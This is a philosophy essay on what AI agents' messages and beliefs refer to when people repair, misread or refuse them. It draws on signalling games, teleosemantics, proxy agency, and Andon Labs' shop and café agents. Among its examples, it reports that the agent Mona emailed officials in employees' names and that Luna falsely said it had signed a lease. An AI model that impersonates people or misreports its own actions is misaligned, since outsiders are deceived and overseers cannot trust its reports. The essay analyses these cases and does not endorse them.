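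Authority matters at the post office because only someone with the clerk's authority can register a parcel. Strictly speaking, the clerk is a proxy for the post office, not for the agent. When the clerk makes the entry, the post office registers the parcel, much as the United States enters into a treaty when the Senate ratifies it. Dana may also be a proxy, for the shop. If Dana hands over the parcel in the shop's name, the record will show the shop as the sender, although nobody else from the shop is there.

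An employee is not automatically a proxy. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, points out that employees owe their employer certain services, but their conduct remains their own, even when the employer has to pay for the consequences. Dana provides a service by cycling to Mill Lane, whereas the shop itself acts through Dana when Dana signs a form on its behalf with the authority to do so.

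Proxy agency also allows for choices that the principal leaves open. Suppose someone gives a financial adviser a power of attorney and the freedom to choose investments. In Ludwig's account, this person intentionally manages their money through the adviser, but does not intentionally buy the particular shares the adviser picks. Similarly, the agent intentionally had a kettle sent to the customer, but did not intentionally send the particular one Dana picked from the six.

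Garcia-Godinez would object to calling Dana a means. He says that people act "through" a proxy, not "by means of" one, because a proxy makes decisions, unlike a means such as a map. Ludwig likewise describes a speaker as cooperating with an audience, not using it as an instrument. This is a fair objection to the comparison with a van, but the fourth position does not need that comparison so long as Dana's decisions can be part of how the agent achieves its goal. A simple model of signalling shows how those decisions can also help give the agent's messages their meaning.

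### Two addresses and two signals

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game with two players. The sender knows the state of the world but can only send a signal. The receiver sees only the signal but can act on it, and the result matters to both. The shop is much like this, because the agent has seen the order but cannot carry anything, while Dana can carry a kettle but has not seen the order.

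Suppose the shop has only two customers for kettles, at 12 and 14 Mill Lane, and the next order is equally likely to come from either. When an order arrives, the agent sends Dana a red dot or a blue dot, and Dana takes a kettle to one of the houses. Both the agent and Dana want the kettle to reach the person who ordered it. The dots have never been used before, so whatever they come to mean must depend on what the agent and Dana do with them.

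If the agent sends red for number 12 and blue for number 14, and Dana always follows the same rule, every kettle reaches the right house and the success rate is 1. If Dana ignores the dots and tosses a coin, the rate falls to 0.5. If Dana follows the dots 80 per cent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, the rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. In general, if Dana follows the dots a proportion *q* of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, the rate is *q* + (1 − *q*)/2.

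| What the agent does | What Dana does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Red for 12, blue for 14 | Red to 12, blue to 14 | 1 |
| Red for 12, blue for 14 | Follows that rule 80% of the time, otherwise tosses a coin | 0.9 |
| Red for 12, blue for 14 | Always tosses a coin | 0.5 |
| Red for 12, blue for 14 | Always goes to 12 | 0.5 |
| Red for 12, blue for 14 | Red to 14, blue to 12 | 0 |
| Red for 14, blue for 12 | Red to 14, blue to 12 | 1 |

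The first and last rows are equally good. One pairs red with number 12 and the other pairs it with number 14, and nothing about the colour favours either pairing. When the rules conflict, as in the fifth row, either the agent or Dana has to change, and it does not matter which.

Lewis assumed that the players choose their rules rationally and have common knowledge of the game, meaning that each knows how it works, knows that the other knows, and so on. These are strong assumptions to make about a program. *Communication and Representation* (2020) explains that the philosopher Brian Skyrms dropped both and showed that natural selection can produce the same kind of signalling. The outcome then depends on how well a pair of rules works, not on what either player thinks would be best.

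Learning can play a similar role. Suppose the agent and Dana start by choosing at random, and after each successful delivery both become more likely to do the same thing again. They will tend to settle into one of the two perfect arrangements without anyone having decided what red should mean. The dots would then have a use, even if we hadn't established whether the agent has intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a useful signal still lacks the literal meaning of an English sentence, so the model does not refute their argument. But it offers a way for a message to be about a house even if their argument succeeds.

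The dots carry the same information whatever Dana does, even if Dana deletes every message unread. As Franke explains in *Signal meaning*, Skyrms calculates this information only from how likely each state of the world is and how likely the sender is to send each signal in that state. Before a dot arrives, the chance that the order came from number 12 is 0.5. If the agent sends red only for number 12, that chance rises to 1 after a red dot, so the dot carries one bit of information.

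But information alone does not determine what a dot means. Suppose the customer at number 12 always pays by card and the one at number 14 always pays by bank transfer. A red dot then carries as much information about the payment method as about the address. This resembles Ostertag's problem about water and oxygen, because the signal's causal history involves both things. Red is connected with the address in particular because Dana uses it to choose a house.

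The philosopher Ruth Millikan built a theory of meaning around this role of the user. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, a sign represents something only in relation to a producer, who makes it, and a consumer, who uses it, and each can do its job only if the other does. *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* adds that a signal represents the conditions under which the behaviour it guides in the receiver produces the benefits that behaviour is supposed to produce. These are the benefits that explain why the signalling system exists.

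Vervet monkeys, the standard example, run into the trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. *Teleosemantics* takes these responses to determine what the calls represent. Running into a tree helps a monkey survive if a leopard is nearby, so the first call means that a leopard is nearby. The other two calls are about eagles and snakes. By the same reasoning, going to number 12 after a red dot gets the kettle to the buyer only if the buyer lives at number 12, so the red dot means that the buyer lives there.

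This is close to success semantics, except that it involves two participants. Ramsey's chicken both has the belief and avoids the caterpillar, whereas here the agent sends the dot and Dana makes the bicycle ride whose success matters. The delivery counts towards content because the signal is for Dana to use.

Millikan applies the theory to states inside a mind as well as to signals between individuals. In the agent, one step of the program reads the order form and writes "12" in the customer file, and another step reads the file and chooses a dot. The entry is useful for this purpose only if the buyer lives at number 12. On Millikan's approach, the entry could mean that the buyer lives there, even though a person on a bicycle carries out the last part of the process that uses it.

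Dana's freedom to ignore messages makes the dots less useful but does not change their content. Suppose Dana follows the dots 80 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses a house by coin toss. Half of the coin-toss deliveries go to the right house by luck, which raises the success rate from 0.8 to 0.9. The dots do not guide these lucky deliveries, so the deliveries do not affect what the dots mean. The dots would lack content on Millikan's account only if neither Dana nor anyone else ever followed them, because no behaviour would then give them content.

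In the signalling model, a delivery can be mistaken because content depends on the rule that explains why the signals have been useful, and a single delivery can break that rule. If Dana takes a kettle to number 14 after a red dot at the end of a long day, Dana has made a mistake. The model therefore avoids the problem of the Chicago newcomer, whose reading of "chips" could never be wrong if it determined what the request meant. The newcomer likewise made a mistake, by departing from a practice that other people in Chicago had already established.

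For ordinary English, the relevant users are a very large group. People write addresses because countless readers have used them to find houses, and Dana is only one of those readers. If Dana began taking everything addressed to number 12 to number 14, the meaning of "12" would not change. Dana's own habits matter much more for the dots, or for a phrase like "the usual place". The model is therefore compatible with inherited reference, and it also explains why earlier uses of a word were worth repeating.

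The theory can also deal with orders that nobody has placed before. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes how a user's intention can give a screwdriver the function of driving one particular screw into one particular piece of wood. A message about a new order could get its particular job in a similar way. If an intention were always needed, the dispute about whether language models have intentions would return. But the rule "red for number 12" already applies to new orders without one, just as a monkey's call can be about a leopard that no monkey has seen before.

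Millikan's requirement that producers and consumers depend on each other is controversial. *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals* (2022) argues that many animal signals do not involve such cooperation, and proposes that consumers alone determine content. That would give whoever uses the agent's messages more power over what they mean. Suppose a thief intercepts the dots and uses any dot, red or blue, as a sign that Dana has left the shop. Millikan can say that this use is not part of the dots' meaning because the agent does not send them to help the thief. But the thief is also a consumer, so a theory that considers only consumers needs some other reason to exclude this use. Dana and the agent do cooperate, so Millikan's version fits the kettle case well, but it may fit less well when an agent haggles with a supplier who would gain from misleading it.

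### Whose authority is it?

Proxy agency faces an objection that does not arise for monkeys. To act through Dana as a proxy, an AI agent must be able to authorise Dana, and it may have no standing to authorise anyone. Garcia-Godinez holds that the principal and the proxy must both be capable of intentional action, and that principals can authorise only what they could legitimately do themselves. For example, someone who does not own a house cannot authorise an estate agent to sell it. Likewise, if a program cannot own a shop or hold an account with the post office, it cannot, as a shop owner or account holder, authorise Dana to act for it. Any authority Dana has must then come from the company that operates the agent.

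The agent might still pass that authority on. Ludwig describes chains of authorisation, in which a firm authorises a manager to hire people who will represent the firm. Garcia-Godinez accepts the rule that "the proxy of my proxy is my own proxy", unless the original authorisation excludes it. The company could then authorise the agent, and the agent could authorise Dana.

But a proxy in the middle of a chain must also be able to accept the role and act on it. Garcia-Godinez contrasts proxies with a dog, whose owner may have to pay for damage it does but cannot authorise it to do anything. Whether an AI agent is more like a manager or a dog in this respect depends on the same question about intentions that divides Koch from his critics. If it is like the dog, the company can authorise Dana directly by telling its staff to act on the agent's messages. The messages would then work somewhat like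 an automatic rota, which shows employees what the company wants done but isn't an employee.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for AI agents that hand tasks to one another and to people. It defines delegation as more than dividing a task into parts. Delegation also includes a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, clear roles and boundaries, and some way for the parties to establish trust.

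The framework's rules for permissions require an agent that transfers authority for part of its task to pass on only the permissions that part needs. Suppose the company lets its agent read the whole customer file, spend up to $500 a week on postage and send staff on errands. If the agent asks Dana to register one parcel, it should give Dana access to only one customer's address and enough money for one fee. The framework also allows for rules about which permissions an agent may grant at all, because an agent can be competent to do something without being a good judge of who else should do it.

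None of this requires the agent to be the original source of authority. Someone has to give the agent permissions before it can pass any on, and in the shop the company does this. The framework is a proposal for building systems, so it does not establish that a post office or a court would recognise the transfer.

Tomašev and colleagues also say that somebody has to verify a task before it is finished. In their framework, verification "transforms a provisional output into a settled fact" within a market of agents, which can release a payment or determine who is liable. Verifying that the kettle has arrived might settle whether Dana gets paid, but if the verifier is wrong, the kettle is still in the shop. Checking the record of a registration comes much closer to checking the outcome itself.

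Standing does not seem to matter in the same way for reference. Ludwig discusses a court-appointed guardian who manages a child's property. The guardian acts for the child, but the child does not buy and sell through the guardian, because the child never authorised the arrangement. Suppose the child asks the guardian to sell a pony, and the guardian does. On Ludwig's account, the child has not sold anything, but the child's request still referred to the pony, and the sale fulfilled it.

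An example from Garcia-Godinez also supports the view that words can be about something without authorising anyone to act. Brian kills Scott because someone ordered him to. Brian is not that person's proxy, since nobody can authorise a murder, yet the order is plainly about Scott. Similarly, vervet monkeys make calls about leopards without authorising anyone to climb a tree.

Authority can still determine whether an official outcome occurs. Suppose the post office registers parcels only for account holders, and the company never allowed Dana to use its account. The clerk's entry may then be void, and if so, the agent has failed to get the parcel registered. But registration must already have been its goal, since otherwise this would not be a failure. On success semantics, Dana's authority is one more condition for the request to work, like having a kettle in stock. The agent's belief that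 Dana may act for the shop can be false while its other beliefs about the parcel are true.

Standing matters more directly when an agent describes an official act as its own. If only a person or a company can be the registered sender, an agent's message "I have registered your parcel" is false when "I" refers to the program. It may be true when "I" refers to the shop, as many customers would assume. The same question arose when an AI shopkeeper said that it had signed a lease. Someone who objects that a program cannot sign a lease already assumes that the statement is about a lease.

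## When people repair, misread or refuse the agent's messages

People repair an agent's message when they correct a wrong or incomplete message before acting on it, as Dana does by reading "21 Mill Lane" but taking the kettle to number 12, the correct address. People can also misread a message or decide to ignore it. Success semantics explains a belief's content in terms of successful action, so it has a problem if Dana's repairs make the agent succeed as often when its belief is false as when it is true.

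### Four couriers

Some invented figures show how large the problem could be. If the address is right, a courier who takes every message literally gets the kettle to the customer 95 per cent of the time. If the address is wrong, the kettle still arrives 2 per cent of the time, perhaps because a neighbour takes it round. Whether the agent's belief about the address is true therefore changes the chance of delivery by 93 percentage points.

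Suppose that Dana repairs nine wrong addresses in ten, and that a repaired delivery goes as well as one with the right address from the start. The success rate for wrong addresses is then 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 2 = 85.7 per cent. The rate for right addresses is still 95 per cent, so the difference shrinks to about 9 points.

The table adds a courier who misreads one address in ten and another who ignores nine messages in ten. It assumes that misreading always leads to a wrong house.

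| What the courier does | Success if the address is right | Success if it is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every message literally | 95% | 2% | 93 points |
| Repairs nine wrong addresses in ten | 95% | 85.7% | 9.3 points |
| Misreads one address in ten | 85.7% | 2% | 83.7 points |
| Ignores nine messages in ten | 9.5% | 0.2% | 9.3 points |

The percentage-point difference in success between right and wrong addresses is the same whether the courier repairs messages or ignores most of them. When the courier ignores most messages, the agent seldom succeeds, but its success depends no less on having a true belief: it is still 47.5 times as likely to succeed with the right address as with a wrong one. When the courier repairs messages, the agent often succeeds even if its belief is false, and the right address makes success only 1.1 times as likely.

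When Dana repairs addresses, a successful delivery depends on the address being right or Dana correcting it. The kettle arrives 95 per cent of the time if that condition holds and 2 per cent if it fails, which is again the full difference of 93 points. A theory that equates content with whatever success depends on seems to imply that the agent believes "the customer lives at number 21, or Dana will correct the address". But the entry in the file contains nothing about Dana. On this reading, a wrong entry would also count as true whenever Dana caught the mistake, so the agent would be wrong about an address only when nobody noticed.

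### Refusals and other obstacles

Refusal raises a different problem, because the agent can fail even when all its beliefs are true. This conflicts with Whyte's principle that true beliefs guarantee success. Philosophers had attacked that principle long before the question of couriers arose.

Robert Brandom argued in 1994 that ignorance threatens success as much as error does. Dokic and Engel illustrate this with someone who reaches for a drink without knowing that the glass is glued to the table. The attempt shows that they didn't believe it was glued, but not that they believed it wasn't, since they may never have considered the question. The list of possible obstacles seems endless. John Perry adds that a person reaching for a glass in space would get water in the face, but hardly anyone who picks up a glass has a belief about gravity.

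An agent may well have expectations about whether people will refuse its requests. Mona, the AI agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, sent emails in employees' names to the city's alcohol licensing department. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, it reasoned that officials would respond faster to a human name. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, citing NBC News, reports that Luna, the agent in the company's San Francisco shop, booked an early-morning router delivery for Sunday without checking whether its human contact would be available. Even if Luna was right about the router, the address and the date, there might have been nobody there to open the door.

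Whyte answers that anyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way. If Dana refuses, that belief is false, and the failure no longer counts against the principle. Nanay replies that this extra belief cannot both motivate the agent and guarantee success. The belief an agent needs in order to be motivated is too weak to guarantee success, because people often try things that they think have only a fair chance of working. If the belief is instead whatever has to be true for the action to succeed, its truth guarantees success by definition, and the principle is uninformative.

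Dokic and Engel defend the principle without supposing that people think about every obstacle. On their view, an agent implicitly believes something if the experience of acting would justify it in forming that belief. Someone who has just lifted a glass is in a position to know that it wasn't glued down, even if they never think about it. Likewise, an agent that knows the kettle has arrived is in a position to know that Dana did not refuse.

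But this defence works only when the action succeeds. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, points out that Whyte's principle needs a false belief to explain why an action failed, and failing to lift a glass does not justify believing that it was loose. If Dana leaves the kettle in the shop, the agent's experience gives it no grounds for an implicit belief that Dana went. The objection seems decisive against this defence, although an agent that explicitly expected Dana to go would have an ordinary false belief.

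The account of implicit belief does handle repair sensibly. If Dana would have corrected a wrong address, the agent cannot infer from the kettle's arrival that the address in its file is correct.

### Other uses of the address

Dana's repairs do not help with posted invoices or delivery charges, which also count under Whyte's principle. They also do not help if the company asks the agent for an accurate list of customers' addresses. If the agent copies "21 Mill Lane" from its file, the list is wrong, even if Dana reliably takes kettles to number 12.

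These other actions distinguish the two conditions. If the address is right or Dana will correct it, most deliveries will go well, but the list or the charge may still be wrong. If the address is right, all the actions go well, so the principle gives the belief its usual content, even if Dana's deliveries alone would not.

The delivery charge is a better example than the list for a defender of Whyte. The agent wants to recover the cost of the trip, and somebody could check whether it did against the company's accounts without first deciding what the file means. But the agent wants the list to be accurate, which means its entries must be true, so explaining what the agent wants seems to require already knowing what the entries say.

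Dokic and Engel give a similar answer to the old objection that false beliefs are sometimes useful. They consider all the actions a belief would lead to, not only the ones an agent happens to take. González de Prado Salas mentions someone who wrongly thinks the four o'clock train leaves at five but catches it because their watch is an hour fast. Catching the train this way doesn't make the belief true, since the same belief would make them miss it on a day when the watch was right.

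González de Prado Salas doubts that comparing actions can ever fully isolate what a belief is about. Someone believes that the water in a pot is boiling. If they cook pasta in it, they may fail because the pasta is rotten, so success depends on more than whether the water is boiling. Rotten pasta would not matter if they instead used the water to set a thermometer to 100°C. But salt in the water could spoil the reading and not the pasta, and very low air pressure would spoil both. A third action might succeed despite the low air pressure, but all three would fail if somebody knocked the pot over.

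No matter how many actions we compare, they may all share a condition that isn't part of the belief. Brandom suggested subtracting the conditions that also matter to actions based on other beliefs. González de Prado Salas replies that this could remove too much. For example, the agent may believe that the customer lives at 12 Mill Lane and that 14 Mill Lane has a blue door. Both beliefs require Mill Lane to exist, so subtracting everything they share would remove the street from the content of both.

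This is a good objection to the claim that success alone determines content. But repair is an easier case than the pot, because we know which condition we want to exclude and can name actions that it doesn't affect. This answer works only if the agent can take such actions. González de Prado Salas says that young children and animals may use a representation for too few purposes to separate its content from everything else their success requires. A simple dispatch program that used addresses only in messages to Dana would have the same problem. We could imagine what the program would do if it also sent invoices, but, as he argues about agents in general, we have no basis for choosing among the many possible extensions.

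The difficulty would also return if people corrected every use of the file. A bookkeeper might fix the invoices, an office manager the list and Dana the deliveries, all from better records of their own. The agent's entry would then have almost no effect, and we could fairly ask whether it still worked as a belief about the address.

### Normal deliveries

Another reply, Perry's, is that a belief's truth ensures success only in normal conditions. Dokic and Engel reject this because they think any condition that success requires is part of the belief's truth condition. Their view is awkward in Dana's case, because the truth condition would then seem to include Dana's habit of correcting addresses, unless the agent's other actions exclude it.

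If "normal" means "usual", the reply fails, because in this shop Dana usually corrects a wrong address. We also can't define normal conditions as those in which the agent succeeds because its belief is true, since we would need to know the belief's content before we could apply the definition. González de Prado Salas raises this circularity problem for any appeal to normal circumstances.

On Millikan's theory, the conditions that matter are the historical ones under which a representation did whatever explains its continued use. Suppose that one address in twenty is wrong. Of every 1,000 deliveries, 950 have the right address, and about 902 of these succeed. The other 50 have a wrong address, and thanks to Dana about 43 of them succeed. The shop keeps using the file mainly because of the 902 successful deliveries with the right address, so an entry in the file represents where a customer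 lives.

But if half the addresses were wrong, about 475 successful deliveries would have the right address and 428 a wrong one. A company might still keep such a file, perhaps because Dana can use it to see who ordered something, but there would be much less reason to say that the number beside the name represents where the customer lived.

It also matters how Dana corrects the addresses, since two different methods can give the same average difference of 9.3 points. In the first, Dana knows by heart where nine customers in ten live and never looks at their house numbers. The address in the message makes no difference to those customers' deliveries and the full difference of 93 points to the rest, which averages 9.3. In the second, Dana follows the number unless something looks wrong, such as a house number that the street doesn't have, and then phones the customer. Nine mistakes in ten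 look wrong, so each customer's address makes a difference of 9.3 points.

If Dana phones when something looks wrong, the number still guides every ordinary delivery. If Dana relies on memory, the number guides only deliveries to unfamiliar customers, but those are enough to give the numbers a use. We can treat repaired deliveries like the coin-toss deliveries in the signalling model, which did not affect what the dots meant. The number 21 did not send Dana to number 12, so that delivery is no reason to think that "21" means number 12, or that it means something about Dana.

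This causal test avoids the circle because we do not have to settle what the number means before asking whether a different number would have sent Dana elsewhere. But it does not answer the wider objection. Every delivery that the number guides also requires working brakes, and González de Prado Salas argues that Millikan's theory, like success semantics, has no sure way to exclude such conditions from the content.

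In Simon Blackburn's version, as González de Prado Salas explains it, a term refers to a thing if actions based on the term, when they succeed, typically do so partly because of something about that thing. This allows for refusals because it concerns only successful actions. It also allows for occasional repairs. Deliveries to "12 Mill Lane" typically succeed because of something about number 12, such as the customer living there, even if Dana occasionally corrects a message that says "21". González de Prado Salas objects that what counts as the explanation for a success depends on the interests of whoever is asking. A manager might explain a delivery by the address, while a bicycle mechanic might explain it by the brakes.

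### Stopping at the message

Nanay gives up applying success semantics to all beliefs and limits it to the states that immediately guide an action. For example, when someone reaches for an apple, a state that represents its position, size and weight directs the hand. He calls these states pragmatic representations and argues that they are not beliefs. People wearing goggles that shift everything to the left miss when they throw a ball at a basket, but improve with practice. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they readjust. Their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same while they readjust, so something else must be guiding the throw.

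Nanay also replaces the guarantee of success with a probability. A pragmatic representation is correct under the conditions that make the action it guides more likely to succeed, regardless of the agent's other mental states. For example, a person who represents an apple's position correctly is more likely to grasp it, even though the apple might explode when touched.

The agent's belief about the address still meets the ordinary standard of raising a probability, though only by 9 points when Dana repairs most mistakes. It fails Nanay's stricter standard because whether the address helps depends on the agent's other beliefs, such as which customer ordered the kettle. The agent's closest equivalent to a pragmatic representation is whatever state selects Dana's account and sends the text. That state succeeds when the message reaches Dana's phone, before Dana can repair, misread or refuse it.

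Nanay's restriction avoids the problem of repair by leaving out Mill Lane. He accepts a similar result in his own example, in which Judy wants to slap Archibald Leach, better known as Cary Grant. The state guiding Judy's hand represents where the man's face is, not who he is. Nanay assigns the man's identity to more complex states, such as beliefs and prior intentions, and leaves their content for another theory to explain. The customer's address would also belong to these more complex states.

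González de Prado Salas argues that the theory has trouble even with simple movements. When a frog in the Northern Hemisphere shoots its tongue at a fly, it is more likely to catch the fly if the fly is there too, but the frog surely doesn't represent the fly as being in the Northern Hemisphere. Choosing the condition that raises the probability most does not help, because the frog is even more likely to succeed if the fly is in the right place and there is no gust of wind. The weather would then become part of what the frog represents. The same problem arises with the four couriers. "The address is right or Dana will correct it" raises the chance of a delivery by 93 points, while "The address is right" raises it by only 9, so this rule would imply that the agent has a belief about Dana.

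### Luna's shop and Mona's café

The agents in Andon Labs' two businesses depend on people. *The barista is human* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that the company told one agent, Mona, to try to run a café profitably, be friendly and work out the details on its own. Mona hired two baristas and manages them over Slack, a workplace messaging service.

The best-known incident began when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. According to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), the staff told Mona they couldn't cook the eggs. Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

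The order for eggs was the agent's own mistake. Nobody misread the order, and the supplier sent what Mona had asked for, as a literal courier would. It is less clear whether a false belief caused the mistake. Mona may have believed that the café had a stove, or may never have considered the question. In the second case, the missing stove would be an ignored obstacle like Brandom's. Mona's suggestion about the oven is a clearer case of error, because it depended on the false assumption that the oven could cook eggs safely. The baristas declined to follow it.

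When Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit, it enclosed a sketch it had generated without having seen the street. The police refused the sketch and sent it back for revision. They could have repaired the application by drawing the street themselves, but they left that to Mona. It eventually got the permit.

In San Francisco, Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while using a contractor platform's country menu. Afghanistan comes first in most alphabetical lists of countries, so Luna probably failed to change the selection or picked the wrong entry. This was another of the agent's own errors, since no painter had yet misunderstood anything.

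Luna also said it had signed the shop's lease, although the law required a human notary. Moneywise quotes one of the founders confirming that they had signed it themselves. Andon Labs also formally employs the two full-time workers Luna chose, and guarantees their wages. In employing them, the company supplies a legal standing that the agent may lack, rather than correcting anyone's mistake.

| What happened | How to classify it |
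|---|---|
| Mona orders 120 eggs for a café with no stove | Agent's own error |
| Baristas decline to cook the eggs in the oven | Refusal |
| Police return Mona's sketch of the street | Agent's own error, then refusal |
| Luna looks for a painter in Afghanistan | Agent's own error |
| Luna says that it signed the lease | Agent's own error |
| Andon Labs employs the people Luna chose | Neither an error nor a repair |

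### What the four positions predict

If words inherit their reference from earlier speakers, none of these events should change what the agents' words were about. That fits the record well. "Afghanistan" in the menu referred to Afghanistan, whatever Luna was trying to select, which is why the selection was a mistake. Likewise, "21 Mill Lane" still refers to number 21 while Dana cycles to number 12. But this position is little help in explaining the agents' goals, such as why Luna's goal was to get a painter to San Francisco.

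These cases are a bigger problem for the view that reference depends on the person who carries out the request. If Dana's reading determined what the message meant, "21 Mill Lane" would have meant number 12, and Dana would have had nothing to repair. Refusals are an even bigger problem, because nobody carries out the request. The baristas had to understand that Mona was asking them to put eggs in the oven before they could object that the eggs would explode. A defender of the view could say that understanding a request is enough to fix its reference, but then it would no longer matter whether anyone carried it out.

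The couriers' results count against the view that an intermediary's free decision breaks the agent's connection with Mill Lane. A literal courier and one who repairs addresses both act freely, so on that view they should damage the connection equally. But the truth of the agent's belief makes a difference of 93 points with the literal courier and 9 with the one who repairs addresses. The supplier in Stockholm was also free to refuse Mona's order, yet the number of eggs that arrived was the number she had asked for. The more limited view that an intermediary's knowledge may explain the success instead of the agent's belief correctly predicts the difference between the couriers.

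If people are part of the agent's means, content should extend through them as long as what they do depends on what the message says. The egg supplier meets this condition, and so do the baristas Mona hired when they follow its instructions. The founders who signed the lease don't meet it, because Andon Labs signed before handing the shop over to Luna, so nobody signed because of a message from Luna. This position therefore also implies that Luna's statement was false, without assuming that a program could never sign anything through a person. Explaining Dana's repairs requires something more, either the agent's other uses of the address or the distinction between deliveries that the message guides and those it does not.

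None of the incidents in the table is a clear case of repair or misreading. After Mona missed a supplier's deadline, a barista came in on his day off to receive an emergency order at five in the morning. According to Sprudge, the staff take sandwiches off the menu when Mona orders bread too late. In both cases people dealt with the results of a mistake, but they did not correct a message before acting on it.

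Repairs may still be common in these businesses. A worker who quietly corrects a house number gives journalists nothing to report, so published anecdotes will tend to overrepresent the mistakes that nobody caught. Refusals may also go unnoticed. In Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI*, an employee at the San Francisco shop described the job as the easiest he had ever had and his AI supervisor, Luna, as "a damn near non-entity". His remark suggests that Luna's instructions put little pressure on him, but it doesn't show how many he ignored.

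More supervision would make repair more common. Willison objects that the experiments waste the time of suppliers and police who never agreed to take part, and wants human operators to check any action that affects outsiders. Suppose an operator caught nine in ten wrong addresses and Dana independently caught nine in ten of the rest. Only one wrong address in a hundred would get past both, so a false belief would lower the agent's rate of successful deliveries by less than one percentage point. That would be good for customers, but we could learn almost nothing from the deliveries about whether the file was right.

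The agent may not know how much help it is getting. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the agent's voice, Luna says it makes most of its dozens of daily decisions without human input. That claim doesn't cover what people do with the decisions afterwards. If Dana takes the kettle to number 12 and writes back only "done", the agent's file will still list number 21.

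## Reports and corrections that people send back

Dana's "done" is a report, because it tells the agent how the errand turned out. "The customer lives at number 12, not 21" would be a correction, because it tells the agent that something it believes is wrong. Reports make it hard to tell what the agent wanted. An agent that stops work on reading "done" may have wanted the customer to have the kettle, or may only have wanted to receive the message. Corrections raise the question of whether the agent treats people as authorities on what its words refer to.

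### The kettle or the message

Suppose the agent closes an order whenever Dana writes "done", and Dana writes it after every delivery and at no other time. The agent's behaviour then fits the goal that the customer has the kettle just as well as the goal that Dana says so. To tell the goals apart, we have to look at cases where only one of them is met.

| What happened | An agent that wants the delivery | An agent that wants the report |
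|---|---|---|
| Delivered and reported | Has what it wanted | Has what it wanted |
| Delivered but not reported | Stops once the customer writes to say thank you | Keeps asking Dana for a message |
| Reported but not delivered | Reopens the order when the customer complains | Has no reason to act on the complaint |
| Neither delivered nor reported | Sends Dana again or finds another courier | Asks Dana to write "done" |

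An agent that wants the delivery will also stop work after a false "done", because it believes that the kettle has arrived, so stopping doesn't show which goal it has. The two goals lead to different behavior only when the agent learns the truth or has to choose between them in advance. Dana might write, "My phone is dying. I can mark this as done now and take the kettle on Monday, or take it now and not report back tonight." An agent that wants the customer to have the kettle today should choose the second option.

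One choice would not show whether the agent wants deliveries or reports. An agent that wants deliveries may also need a report for the accounts, and an agent that wants reports may expect an angry customer to make Dana withdraw a false report. As with the address in the agent's file, we would have to compare many actions to see which goal explains them best.

### Proof of an errand

Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in their review of AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, that checking an agent's work means comparing the observed state of the world with the objective. Asking the same model whether it thinks it succeeded is not enough. Dana's message is better evidence than the agent's own opinion, but it is still a report rather than an observation of the delivery. How strong that evidence is depends on how easily Dana could have sent the message without making the delivery. Dana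 could type "done" from behind the counter, but a photograph of the parcel on the right doorstep usually requires a trip to Mill Lane.

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands like Dana's. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes an early listing for someone to collect a registered package from a post office. Workers are paid once the work is done, so somebody has to decide when the work is done.

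YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, studied what requesters demanded in 779 task listings, nearly all from RentAHuman, on 31 May 2026. Requesters most often wanted written confirmation, in 57.8 per cent of listings. They wanted photographs in 37.1 per cent, video in 26.6 per cent and proof of location in only 10.7 per cent, although 48.5 per cent of the tasks involved acting in the physical world. These figures do not show how often a photograph served as a check, because the coding did not separate proof of a task from the task itself, which might be to photograph a shop window.

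The listings are even weaker evidence of what AI agents want. The site labelled the requester as human in 676 of them and as an agent or bot in 72, and those 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Three-quarters of the agent-or-bot listings involved physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55.3 per cent of the human ones. YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data and treats the difference as a hypothesis. Even if the difference is real, agents may post more physical errands without being any keener to confirm the results.

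Most of the large published numbers about RentAHuman are counts of sign-ups, not errands. Its founder announced 10,000 users within 48 hours, and about two weeks after the launch the site reported 539,000 registered workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found 303 public listings on 20 February. These had 12,049 places for workers in total, since a single listing can have hundreds. Semafor wrote of "more than 11,000 job ads", which was probably also a count of places.

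Only 37 of the 303 listings had the status "completed", and only two of those showed a worker. Requesters can apparently close a listing without hiring anyone through it. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes the same shortage of paid work, and its reporter earned nothing. An agent would often have little reason to take "completed" on this site as evidence of a finished errand.

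### Feedback in training and messages at work

On Whyte's account, a simple desire is for whatever both ends the desire and reinforces the behaviour that led to that result. A false report of "done" closes the order just as a true one does. Whether the false report also reinforces what the agent did depends on how the agent learns.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that learning can connect a language model's internal states with the world. They set two conditions. First, a state must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire. A model can meet this condition indirectly, because the people who wrote its training text were in contact with the things they wrote about. Second, the state must have been selected, through evolution, learning or training, because it carried that information. In their view, this selection gives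 the state a function that it can fail to perform, so the state can represent something, perhaps wrongly, rather than merely correlate with it.

Their clearest example of selection is training on human feedback. People rank a model's answers to the same prompt by standards such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Developers train a second model to predict the rankings, then use its scores to adjust the first. The first model's immediate task is still to produce the next piece of text. But if some of its internal states survive the adjustment because they help it produce true answers, they acquire a function that depends on the world outside the text. They keep this function even when the model gives a false answer, which counts as a failure to do what training selected them to do.

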